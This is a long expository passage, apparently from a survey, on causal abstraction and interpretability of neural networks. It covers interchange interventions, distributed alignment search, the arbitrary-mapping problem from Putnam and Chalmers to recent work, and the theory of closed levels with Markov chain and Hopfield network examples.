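Most high-level models in science are only roughly right. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, use a model of the El Niño climate pattern as their example. The low level records wind speeds and sea temperatures on a grid across the equatorial Pacific, and the high level has one variable for the wind and one for the temperature. To measure the error of the high-level model, they follow both routes in the commuting condition and ask how far apart they end:

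error = the maximum, over all i and u, of d(τ(run(L, u, i)), run(H, u′, ω(i)))

Here u stands for the low-level background conditions, u′ for the matching high-level conditions, and d for a chosen distance between high-level states. If the background conditions can be matched in several ways, the definition uses the match with the smallest error. An error of zero means that H is a τ-abstraction of L.

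This is a worst-case measure because it takes the maximum. With the made-up cholesterol numbers, the best single prediction for "raise total cholesterol by 10" is a rise of 5 in the risk score, halfway between +30 and −20. This prediction is off by 25 for both diets.

The worst case is sometimes one that nobody would bring about. For example, we could set the average temperature of a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but no ordinary heater does this. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define an average error, which weights each low-level way of carrying out a high-level intervention by its probability. If nine out of ten diets that raise total cholesterol do so through LDL, a model that predicts +30 is right nine times in ten and off by 50 otherwise, for an average error of 5. The drop from 25 to 5 comes entirely from the assumption about diets, so the model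 would do badly where people ate differently.

The size of the error also depends on d, which Beckers and colleagues let the researcher choose. The researcher can give no weight to variables they do not care about. A small error at the low level may become a large one at the high level. In a close election, for example, a low-level model that is wrong about a single voter can be wrong about who won.

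### Neural networks as causal models

Researchers have applied these definitions to neural networks since at least *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest treatment. A network is already a causal model. Its variables are the activities of its neurons, and its weights determine how each neuron depends on earlier ones. Researchers can measure and change all of these exactly, which they cannot do with the weather, a brain or an economy.

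A researcher needs an alignment map to compare a network with an algorithm. The map specifies which neurons correspond to each high-level variable and how to read the variable's value from them. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through a small network that takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, and compares them in pairs. For the first pair, one neuron subtracts the second input from the first and another does the reverse, and any negative result becomes 0. Both neurons are therefore at 0 if the inputs match; otherwise one is at 1 and the other at 0. The alignment map assigns both neurons to the high-level variable "the first pair matches", which is true when their activities are equal. A later row of four neurons corresponds to nothing in the high-level model.

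Interchange interventions test such a map by using values copied from a real run of the same network. Forcing neurons to arbitrary values could instead produce activity that never normally occurs, and the network's response to that activity may reveal little about how it normally works.

Consider a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A researcher suspects that it first adds x and y, stores the sum s in a particular group of neurons, and then adds z. She tests this with the base input (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6).

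1. She works out the value of s for the source input, which is 4 + 5 = 9.
2. She works out what the algorithm would output for the base input if s were 9. Since z is still 3, the answer is 9 + 3 = 12.
3. She runs the network on the source input and records the activity of the neurons that are supposed to hold s.
4. She runs the network on the base input, replaces the activity of those neurons with the recorded activity, and lets the later layers continue as usual.
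5. She checks whether the network outputs 12.

In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller and colleagues (2025) call the predicted output (12 here) the counterfactual label. It is not the correct answer to either question, since the base numbers add up to 6 and the source numbers to 15. If the network still outputs 6 after the swap, the chosen neurons made no difference. If it outputs 15, those neurons probably carry information about z as well.

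An output of 12 supports the hypothesis, but this pair of inputs is a poor test. Each source number is 3 more than the corresponding base number, so a network that stored y + z in those neurons would also output 12, from 1 + 11. A better source input would be (4, 6, 9), for which the network should output 13 if the neurons hold x + y, 15 if they hold x + z, and 16 if they hold y + z.

Researchers therefore use many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. If 930 out of 1,000 swaps match, the accuracy is 93%. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) describe this accuracy as a specific case of approximate abstraction. Because it averages pass-or-fail results, we cannot tell from a score of 93% whether the failures are scattered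 or all involve one kind of input.

The accuracy also depends on which swaps the researcher chooses, and Pîslar and colleagues note that the theory does not specify which ones to evaluate. If the base and source inputs have the same value of s, the swap should change nothing, so the network passes even if the chosen neurons have nothing to do with the sum. On a question with two possible answers, a random guess passes half the time. The accuracy therefore means little unless we know how often a wrong hypothesis would pass the same tests.

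### Distributed alignment search

Networks often represent a quantity in neurons that also represent other quantities. In the adding network, for example, two neurons might have activities a = 2s + z and b = 2z − s. The base input (1, 2, 3) has s = 3 and z = 3, so a = 9 and b = 3. The source input (4, 5, 6) has s = 9 and z = 6, so a = 24 and b = 3.

If the later layers correctly recover s + z from these two activities, copying either a alone or both neurons makes the network output 15, while copying b alone leaves the output at 6. Copying whole neurons never gives 12, even though the network does add x and y first.

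The solution is a distributed interchange intervention, in which the researcher swaps values after describing the same activity in different coordinates. The combination (2a − b)/5 equals s, and (a + 2b)/5 equals z. The researcher converts a and b to these coordinates, copies s from the source run, keeps z from the base run, and converts back. This gives a = 21 and b = −3, and the network outputs 12.

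Distributed alignment search looks for suitable coordinates automatically. It starts with an arbitrary rotation of the axes that describe a layer's activity, swaps values along some of the rotated axes, and measures how far the network's outputs are from the algorithm's predictions. It then adjusts the rotation to reduce this difference, leaving the network unchanged, and repeats the process many times. The researcher can then measure interchange intervention accuracy on inputs not used in the search.

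Geiger and colleagues had to extend the theory to cover this method. Constructive abstraction requires separate groups of low-level variables, but s and z share the same two neurons. An ordinary intervention replaces a variable's entire value, so it cannot change s while leaving z alone. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow interventions whose result depends on the value the variable would otherwise have had. For example, "set the tens digit to 7" turns 432 into 472 and 518 into 578.

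They count operations of this kind as interventions on high-level variables only under two conditions. Operations on different targets must give the same result in either order, and a later operation on the same target must override an earlier one. Setting digits meets both conditions, but flipping a value between 0 and 1 fails the second, because a second flip undoes the first instead of replacing it. Under these conditions, changing coordinates translates the network into an equivalent causal model, and the researcher can look for a constructive abstraction of that model.

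Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied a version of distributed alignment search to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave the model an amount of money and a price range, and instructed it to output "yes" if the amount was in the range and "no" otherwise. One hypothesis was that the model checks the amount against the lower and upper limits separately, and outputs "yes" only if the amount passes both checks.

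Suppose the range is $3 to $4. An amount of $2.50 fails only the lower check and $5 fails only the upper one, so the correct answer is no for both. If we take $2.50 as the base input and replace its lower-check result with the one from the $5 run, the hypothesis predicts that the model will output yes. This is a demanding test because neither original run produces that answer.

Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca uses two yes-or-no variables of this kind. The alignment also held when they changed the inputs and the instructions, which makes it less likely that the search had only found a quirk of one set of questions. Still, the task is narrow and the model is small by current standards. The researchers also had to propose the candidate algorithms themselves, because distributed alignment search can only locate variables in a network that someone has already specified.

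### Competing definitions

There are now many definitions of causal abstraction. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, say that the field has neither a unified formalism nor a consensus on which definition suits which situation, and they set out to provide the formalism. They treat a model as something that answers queries, such as "what is the distribution of outputs if somebody sets s?" An abstraction pairs each high-level query Q_H with one or more low-level queries Q_L and requires that

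Q_H ∘ τ = τ ∘ Q_L

where the operation on the right of each ∘ comes first. Summarising the low-level inputs and then answering the high-level query has to give the same result as answering the low-level query and then summarising. This is the commuting condition again, with queries in place of particular interventions. In category theory, the branch of mathematics that Lorenz and Tull use, a family of maps that satisfies such equations for every query is a natural transformation.

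Lorenz and Tull's framework separates two ways of connecting the levels. Rubenstein and colleagues map upward, from a specific low-level intervention such as "set these neurons to these values" to its high-level counterpart, "set s to 9". Lorenz and Tull think it is usually more fundamental to map downward, from a general high-level query about setting s to a low-level query about setting certain neurons. They show that exact transformations, constructive abstractions, interchange interventions and distributed interventions all fit their framework.

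Lorenz and Tull also propose a stricter kind of abstraction, in which each mechanism of the high-level model has to match its own piece of the low-level model. In the adding network, the step that computes s from x and y would have to match a definite part of the network, and so would the step that adds z. Getting the right outputs after every swap would not be enough. The stricter kind is closer to what people usually mean when they say that a network carries out an algorithm step by step. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions meet this standard.

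Englberger and Dhami had independently described causal abstractions as natural transformations. Lorenz and Tull say that this definition needs a correction, after which it covers only this stricter kind. In *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces*, Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf (2024) treat probabilities and the effects of interventions on them as basic, instead of deriving them from equations for each variable. One map then determines how both states and interventions translate, so they do not need a separate ω.

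A common framework makes the definitions easier to compare, but researchers still have to choose between them. Someone who wants to rule out dangerous behaviour would presumably want the worst-case error. But a large network allows too many swaps to test them all, so in practice researchers report averages over a sample. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes statistical guarantees for such causal claims that remain valid no matter when the researcher stops testing. These guarantees can account for sampling uncertainty, but they still depend on the range of interventions the researcher chooses to sample from.

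Researchers also haven't agreed on how to limit alignment maps. Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the theory of Geiger and colleagues allows any change of coordinates that loses no information. The more freedom a researcher has, the easier it is to find some map under which a given network matches a given algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard warn that looser limits may allow too many claims about what a network represents.

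## The problem of arbitrary mappings

If we could match any network to any algorithm by choosing the right alignment map, we would learn nothing about a network from even a perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Philosophers were debating this problem decades before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks, usually by asking whether a rock could be said to implement every computation.

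### A rock that runs every program

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. His target was the view that having a mind is a matter of running the right program. If a rock runs every program, that view implies that rocks have minds. As Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs it, the argument has three premises:

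1. An object implements an automaton during some period if we can label its physical states with the automaton's states so that each physical state causes one with the correct next label.
2. Any labelling will do, even one that gives the same label to physical states with nothing in common.
3. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it.

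A rock can be described as running an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is in a different state in each of the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07, so we can label its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A and the rest B. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input. John Searle argued similarly that his wall could count as running the word processor WordStar, and concluded that computation is relative to an observer.

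Chalmers allows the strange labels, because he doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states, but he argues that the rock does not meet the first premise when we read it properly. A program's rules have to hold reliably, whatever else is going on. If a passing lorry had shaken the rock at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a state with no label. The automaton may also have a rule, such as "from C, go to D", that is never used in these seven minutes, and nothing about the rock corresponds to it. The labels fit only a record of one run, which is much less than a program. Bishop's 2002 rejoinder to Chalmers, *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends only the weaker claim that every open system implements such a record over a finite period.

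Chalmers then shows that a slightly more complicated object avoids his own objection. It needs a clock, which runs through a fixed series of states, and a dial, which stays at its setting. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and each new dial setting provides another series of states, which can be mapped to any automaton states the first run left out. Any object with both parts implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concludes that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because each can only follow a fixed path from its starting state.

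Automata that take input are harder to match, but an object with a dial and a memory of its inputs can match them. For example, one device might output 0 for every number it receives, while another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. With a dial and an input memory, the first device implements the second one's program, even though it never checks whether a number is prime.

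To avoid this result, Chalmers describes each state as a list of values, each stored in its own region of the object. The program's rules must still hold when we change only one value. An arbitrary mapping could meet this condition only if every region recorded the entire previous state of all the regions. A system with three regions would then triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. No such system could exist in practice. Chalmers admits that it would still qualify as an implementation under his definition, and he leaves open how to exclude it.

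### Implementation as causal abstraction

Trained networks break Chalmers's rule because their variables often share neurons. But he needed the rule because without it, a variable's value could depend on the whole system in any way we liked, and his definition would reduce to the simpler one.

Geiger and colleagues propose a definition that allows sharing. A system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after a suitable change of coordinates, which they call a translation. The definition does not specify which translations are suitable, although this choice can greatly affect which algorithms a system counts as implementing.

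Two circuits illustrate the difficulty. Both take two pairs of inputs and output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The first circuit has a gate for each pair and a third gate that compares the two results. The second has a gate for the first pair, another that works out the final answer directly from all four inputs, and a third that copies this answer to the output.

No gate in the second circuit checks whether the second pair matches, but we can work this out, because the pair matches exactly when the first pair's result equals the final answer. If we replace the second gate's value with this comparison, the second circuit translates into the first. The interventions become rather odd, though, because to make the second circuit behave as though the first pair differed, we have to fix one gate and replace another with a new gate that takes only the second pair as input. Whether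 the second circuit implements the first one's algorithm depends on whether we accept such translations.

The same choice matters for representation. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for a part of a system to represent a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information in the task, and the part can misrepresent the property. In the first circuit, the gate for the second pair meets all three. If we force it to signal a mismatch when the inputs match, it misrepresents them and the output is wrong.

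The third condition is difficult to meet if fit is all that matters. Suppose a network follows the first circuit's algorithm, except that it treats one particular mismatched pair as a match. We would like to say that it misrepresents that pair. But an algorithm with this exception written into it fits the network perfectly, and by that algorithm's standard the network has made no mistake. We can only call it an error if we prefer a simpler algorithm that fits slightly worse. (Goals raise a parallel problem, since some goal fits any behaviour, however clumsy.)

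### Any algorithm, and even untrained networks

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a modern version of Putnam's result. If we put no limits on the translation, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite. This is true of texts and digital images.
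- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activity that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the right answer to every input.

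The proof covers interchange interventions, which swap in only values that real runs can produce. It builds the algorithm's predictions into the alignment map. Suppose the algorithm predicts that an adding network will output 12 after a certain swap. The swap produces a combination of values, in the new coordinates, that no ordinary run produces. Ordinary runs therefore don't determine which pattern of neuron activity the map assigns to that combination, and we can choose any unused pattern that makes the network output 12. If activities can be any real number, there are always enough unused patterns, because the swaps can be put in a list and there are too many real numbers to list.

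The map must also track which runs the swapped values came from. In the proof, each new coordinate encodes the layer's entire activity. This is much like Chalmers's impossible system, in which every region records the state of all the others, except that a real number can hold unlimited information without taking up more space. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the proof does not apply to them exactly.

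The experiments are more worrying in practice. Sutter and colleagues first used a small network that decides whether two pairs of inputs match in the same way, which is the same task the two circuits perform. They compared linear maps, like the rotations in distributed alignment search, with non-linear maps, which can bend and stretch the space of activities. With linear maps, accuracy for an algorithm that checks both pairs fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored the results. With non-linear maps, the fall disappeared. The most complex map scored more than 80% on an untrained network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

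The second task used Pythia, a family of small language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one internal variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, including the two that never learned the task. After full training, those two models matched the algorithm less well than before.

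The theorem does not explain these results, since it assumes a network that solves the task. More likely, an untrained model still carries the names through its layers and the map learns to do the rest of the task. On the first task, however, a third algorithm, which copies the first input and works out the answer from there, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was not powerful enough. Geiger and colleagues say that the required translations were strikingly difficult to learn in the experiments, which fits this case but not the Pythia results.

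### Many explanations for one small network

The problem has other sources besides non-linear maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. For example, a circuit can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively for its possible explanations.

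They first looked for circuits, here meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. Each circuit had on average about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, which makes 45,543 explanations in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched them under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 different ways between them. Most of these explanations contradict one another about which gates the network uses or where they are.

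The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. A language model is far larger and trained on far more tasks, so we can't infer from these results how many explanations it would have.

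### The subspace illusion

A linear alignment map that picks out only one direction in a network's activity can also be misleading. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe an illusion that requires two directions. One tracks a feature but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but does not normally vary with the feature.

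In a made-up example, a layer has two activations, p and q. p is 1 when the feature is present and −1 when it is absent, but it has no effect on later layers. q can affect later layers, but it is always 0 in ordinary runs. A researcher takes a run without the feature, where p = −1 and q = 0. She replaces the sum p + q with its value from a run with the feature, which is 1, and keeps the original difference p − q, which is −1. This gives p = 0 and q = 1. Because q now has a value that never occurs in ordinary runs, the network may answer as though the feature were present. The researcher would then wrongly think she had found where the network stores the feature it uses. In ordinary runs p has no effect on later layers and q never changes, so the network's answers must depend on some other part.

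Wu and colleagues replied in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, one argument in the reply was that the explanations still let researchers predict and control the network. Sutter and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues also attributed the illusions to particular ways of evaluating the method, and said that what counts as an illusion depends on how one defines causation. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the original paper and the reply, so the two sides are probably closer than the word "illusion" suggests. The reply is useful for steering a network, because copying p + q does change the answer, but less useful for understanding how the network reaches its answer when nobody interferes.

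### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues say that their triviality problem does not arise with linear ones. In their study, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the largest Pythia model's performance as it learned the name task, while an eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout. They are inclined to see this as support for linear maps but admit that they cannot formally justify that view. Researchers argued similarly about how complex a probe should be, and never settled the question.

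There is some independent reason to prefer linear maps, since later parts of a network can easily use information stored linearly. But Geiger and colleagues describe some small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, that store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a magnitude. Linear maps miss this structure. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a trained large language model that needs a non-linear map. Linear maps therefore seem a reasonable default for language models, though further evidence could change this.

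This limit would not solve the other problems. The subspace illusion needs only a linear map, and Méloux and colleagues found their 159 alignments without changing coordinates. They also doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would help. One explanation might need just one more neuron than a completely different one, which is a poor reason to reject it.

Testing the map on new inputs helps, but ordinary held-out inputs may be too similar to those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues got the perfect scores on untrained Pythia models with sentences they had not used to find the maps. Accuracy was low when the test sentences also shared no names with the sentences used to find the maps.

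Geiger and colleagues think this kind of generalisation separates a good explanation from a mere implementation. They accept that a contrived translation gives a genuine implementation, since it allows perfect control in principle. But we usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in new cases. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces using the first circuit's algorithm, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which linear alignments helped predict how a language model would handle variants of a task, such as deciding whether a price given in Turkish lira is within a range.

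However, we cannot always use generalisation to choose between explanations. Apart from small amounts of noise, the XOR network has only four possible inputs, and every perfect explanation of it already accounts for all four.

Researchers should also run the same search on an untrained network. If it scores as well as the trained one, the score is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. This comparison is easy to run and would have immediately shown that the Pythia scores were not such evidence. However, it mainly tests whether the maps are too flexible. Equal scores don't rule out that the trained network uses the algorithm, because a flexible enough map would give both networks a perfect score. A large gap between the scores also wouldn't show that no other algorithm fits the trained network.

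Finally, we could accept several explanations as equally good. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. This seems right when explanations differ only in how they describe the network and predict the same result for every intervention we care about. It is harder to accept when their predictions differ. Two explanations might fit a network equally well today but predict different behaviour after further training, and at most one of them can be right.

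## Closed levels

To test for causal abstraction, a researcher first has to propose a high-level model. But we can also ask whether a level is worth modelling at all, by checking whether it is closed. A high-level description is closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the full low-level past does.

Closed levels are usually compared with software. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) point out that when a computer runs c = a + b, the value it stores in c depends on the values of a and b, not on what the electrons in its transistors are doing. A programmer who knows a and b would learn nothing more about c by examining the chip. Rosas and colleagues want to know which other systems, including brains, have levels like this, and how to find them.

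### A chain with three states

The simplest case is a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its current state and not on how it got there. Suppose a chain has three states and moves between them with these probabilities:

| From | to a | to b | to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

An observer who cannot tell a from b sees only two states, A (a or b) and C. The chain moves from A to C with probability 0.2, whether it was in a or b, and from C to A with probability 0.4. The observer's two states therefore form a Markov chain of their own. Knowing whether the system is in a or b would help predict whether it will be in b next, but would not improve any prediction about A and C.

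A Markov chain is lumpable if we can group its states so that the groups also form a Markov chain. Rosas and colleagues show that we can group states a and b of a three-state chain in this way exactly when both lead to the third state, c, with the same probability, or p(c|a) = p(c|b).

Suppose instead that from b the chain goes to a with probability 0.1, to b with 0.4 and to c with 0.5. The chance of moving from A to C is now 20% from a and 50% from b. The observer can still estimate this chance from the chain's high-level history. If the chain has just arrived from C, it is equally likely to be in a or b, so the estimate is 35%. The estimate rises to about 36% if the chain stays in A for one more step, and gets close to 37% if it stays longer, because the chain moves from a to b more often than from b to a. Someone who can see the low-level state knows whether the chance is 20% or 50%. The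 observer cannot learn this from the high-level history, however long it is, so the level is not closed.

Most groupings fail in the same way. Even in the original chain, we cannot group a with c, because a leads to b with probability 0.3 and c leads to b with probability 0.2. We cannot group b with c either.

### Grouping histories by what they predict

Researchers often have only a record of measurements, not a list of the system's states. Computational mechanics, the field that Rosas and colleagues build on, provides a way to infer the states from the record. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible sequence of future measurements, however long.

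Consider a traffic light that is red for two minutes and then green for two minutes, and an observer who notes the colour once a minute. The colours do not form a Markov chain, because red is sometimes followed by red and sometimes by green. But the last two colours settle the matter. After "green, red" the next colour is red, and after "red, red" it is green. The light has four causal states, one for each pair of colours, and they contain everything that the timer inside the light could tell us about future colours. The colours are therefore a closed level even though they are not a lumping of the timer's states. (Rosas and colleagues make this point with an abstract cycle of four states.)

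The ε-machine (epsilon-machine) of a process consists of its causal states and the probabilities of moving from one to another while producing each observation. It retains the least information about the past that still allows the best possible predictions.

A high level's ε-machine groups high-level histories by what they predict about the high-level future. Its υ-machine (upsilon-machine) instead groups low-level histories by what they predict about that same future, so it picks out the low-level differences that matter for predicting the high level.

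In the original three-state chain, histories that end in a and histories that end in b predict the same things about A and C, so the υ-machine has two states and matches the ε-machine. In the altered chain, the υ-machine has three states, because a, b and c all give different predictions. The high level's ε-machine has infinitely many, because every extra step in A changes the estimate slightly. A badly chosen level can therefore be harder to describe than the whole system, even though it leaves information out. Rosas and colleagues give a similar example.

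### Three kinds of closure

Write X for the low-level process and Z for the high-level one, where Z = f(X) and f is a coarse-graining. Let E be the causal state of X, E′ the causal state of Z, and U the state of Z's υ-machine. The mutual information I(P; Q) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing P reduces our uncertainty about Q. Rosas and colleagues define three kinds of closure:

- *Informational closure* means that I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z), however long a stretch of the future we consider.
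- *Causal closure* means that the states E′ and U correspond one to one.
- *Computational closure* means that E′ = f\*(E) for some coarse-graining f\*. We can then build the high-level machine by merging states of the low-level machine, without going back to the data.

Their first theorem proves that informational and causal closure always occur together. This is a little surprising, because informational closure involves only a comparison of two quantities, while causal closure requires two machines to have the same states. But the υ-machine keeps only the low-level differences needed to predict Z as well as possible. If the history of Z predicts equally well, it must contain those differences, so the two machines have the same states.

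According to the second theorem, a level with these two properties is also computationally closed, provided that f depends only on the present low-level state. But a computationally closed level need not have both properties. Suppose a system has four states, numbered 1 to 4. From 1 or 3 it moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from 2 or 4 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. An observer sees "heads" when the system is in 1 or 2 and "tails" when it is in 3 or 4. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the observer sees what looks like a series of fair coin tosses. Past tosses do not help predict the next one, so the observer's ε-machine has a single state. Merging all the low-level states gives the same machine, so the level is computationally closed. But anyone who can see the low-level state can predict the next toss with certainty, because 1 and 3 always lead to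 heads and 2 and 4 to tails. The low-level state therefore gives one bit of information about each next toss that the high-level history does not.

This example also depends on how the system starts. If it always starts in state 1, the second toss is certain to be heads. The third theorem covers this dependence. A chain is *strongly* lumpable if a grouping gives a Markov chain whatever the starting probabilities, and *weakly* lumpable if it does so for at least one set of them. When the causal states of a system are strongly lumpable, grouping them gives an informationally and causally closed level. Weak lumpability guarantees only computational closure, which a change in starting conditions can destroy. The result for strong lumpability assumes that the system can reach any causal state from any other and does not follow a fixed cycle like the traffic light's.

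The third theorem could be useful in practice because algorithms for finding lumpable groupings already exist, and researchers can apply them to the causal states instead of the raw data. But they first have to estimate the causal states, which Rosas and colleagues say is the main obstacle in large systems.

### The lattice of levels

A system can have several closed levels, ranging in detail from the full low-level description to one that puts all states in a single group. These two are always closed. The closed levels form a lattice, so any two have a most detailed closed level that summarises both, and a least detailed closed level that both summarise. The original three-state chain has only three closed levels: the full description, one that groups a and b, and one that groups all three states.

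Five states can be grouped in 52 ways and ten states in 115,975, and considering only closed levels rules out many of these groupings. The levels that remain can show how a system is organised. Rosas and colleagues describe a walker who moves at random around a network of communities. All links inside communities are equally strong, and all links between communities are equally weak. If there are two communities of 10 nodes and three of 20, the walker's current community is a closed level. Whether that community is small or large is another, less detailed closed level.

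Some levels are closed for the uninteresting reason that nothing in the system predicts them. Suppose part of a system is pure noise, like a die rolled again at every step. The past rolls predict the next roll as well as a complete description of the system does, because neither predicts it at all. The rolls are therefore a closed level, even though they follow no pattern.

Rosas and colleagues compare the ε-machines of the levels instead of the levels themselves. The ε-machine of a fair die has one state, and so does the ε-machine of a quantity that never changes, so both count as the same trivial computation. If two computers run identical programs in step, their ε-machines also match and count only once. They propose the resulting lattice of ε-machines as a blueprint of which computations a system carries out at which level.

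This comparison can separate levels that look alike. Suppose each cell in a ring holds 0 or 1, and the higher-level record is only whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Under one updating rule, each cell becomes 1 if there is an odd number of 1s among itself and its two neighbours, and otherwise becomes 0. Each old cell then affects three new ones, so an odd total stays odd and an even total stays even. Under a second rule, each cell counts only itself and one neighbour, and the total is even after every step. After the first step, the record never changes under either rule, but it stores one bit about how the ring started under the first rule and nothing under the second.

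### A network that retrieves memories

The case study that comes closest to AI is the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory. Each of its n neurons is either on (+1) or off (−1). The network stores several patterns of + and − in the strengths of its connections. If p¹, p² and so on are the patterns, the connection between neurons i and j has strength

w(i, j) = (1/n) × [p¹(i)p¹(j) + p²(i)p²(j) + …]

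Neurons that agree in most patterns therefore reinforce each other. At each step, neuron j adds up the states of all the neurons, weighted by the strengths of their connections to it. If the total is h(j), the neuron turns on with probability (1 + tanh(βh(j)))/2. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and β controls the amount of randomness.

The high-level description leaves out the individual neurons and records only how much the current state resembles each stored pattern. To calculate the overlap Z¹ with the first pattern, we multiply each neuron's state by its value in the pattern and take the average. The overlap is 1 if the two are identical, −1 if they are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Rosas and colleagues rearrange the formula for h(j) and find that

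h(j) = p¹(j)Z¹ + p²(j)Z² + …

The formula depends on the neurons' current states only through the overlaps. The current overlaps therefore determine the probability of every possible next state, and hence the probabilities of the next overlaps, which makes the overlaps a closed level.

For example, suppose eight neurons store the patterns + + + + − − − − and + + − − + + − −. If the network starts in the first pattern with the first neuron wrong, the overlaps are 0.75 and −0.25. They would be the same if the second, seventh or eighth neuron were wrong instead. Each neuron's chance of being on at the next step is the same from all four of these low-level states. With β = 2, the first neuron turns on with probability 88% and the third with probability 98%. Without randomness, the network restores the first pattern in one step from all four. The network has 256 possible low-level states but only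 25 possible pairs of overlaps.

The closure is exact because the formula for the connection strengths includes a connection from each neuron to itself. Many versions of the network omit these self-connections, and each neuron's next state then also depends slightly on its own current state. The difference is small when the neurons greatly outnumber the patterns.

Rosas and colleagues see this as an objective way to check whether neurons carry out a computation at a higher level, and compare their approach to Marr's levels. They also connect closure with multiple realisability, though the low-level causes still determine which closed levels a system can have. Knowing the patterns also helps a great deal here, because someone given only the connections of a large trained network would have to discover which overlaps to measure.

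### Prediction without intervention

Despite its name, causal closure does not always reveal the effects of interventions. Rosas and colleagues construct causal states from the probabilities in a record, and these states show what an intervention would do only if the record covers everything relevant or the same probabilities would still hold after the intervention. For example, if a record of barometer readings and storms leaves out air pressure, low and high readings belong to different causal states, although moving the needle would not change the weather. When a record is incomplete, Rosas and colleagues treat the causal states as the best guess about causes that the data allow. Interchange interventions avoid this problem because the researcher changes the network directly.

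Researchers can record every activation in a neural network, which puts them in a better position than neuroscientists. But a chatbot's next input comes from a user, whose state is not in the record.

Closure can also be too strict a requirement. Chatbots usually choose each piece of text at random, using probabilities that the network computes, but in ordinary software the random numbers come from a deterministic procedure. Anyone who could read that procedure's internal state could predict the next piece of text exactly. The conversation so far is therefore not a closed level of the whole machine, though it is a good level for most purposes. We could treat the random numbers as an outside input, or we could accept levels that are only nearly closed.

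*Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) objects that closure is too easy to achieve. A high level can be fully consistent with the low level and still add nothing to the system's causal workings, as the most reduced level does in the paper's example. The paper argues that we should measure what each level contributes, and that mutual information is the wrong measure because it depends on which data happen to occur. This dependence matters to an engineer who plans to change a system, but not to one who only wants to forecast it under its usual conditions.

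Closure also differs from emergence in the everyday sense. In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) considers a level well defined if it is closed, but defines an emergent property as one that a system has and its parts lack. If two unconnected machines run side by side, each is a closed level of the pair, but neither is emergent, because each is just one of the pair's parts.

### Symmetry as a source of closed levels

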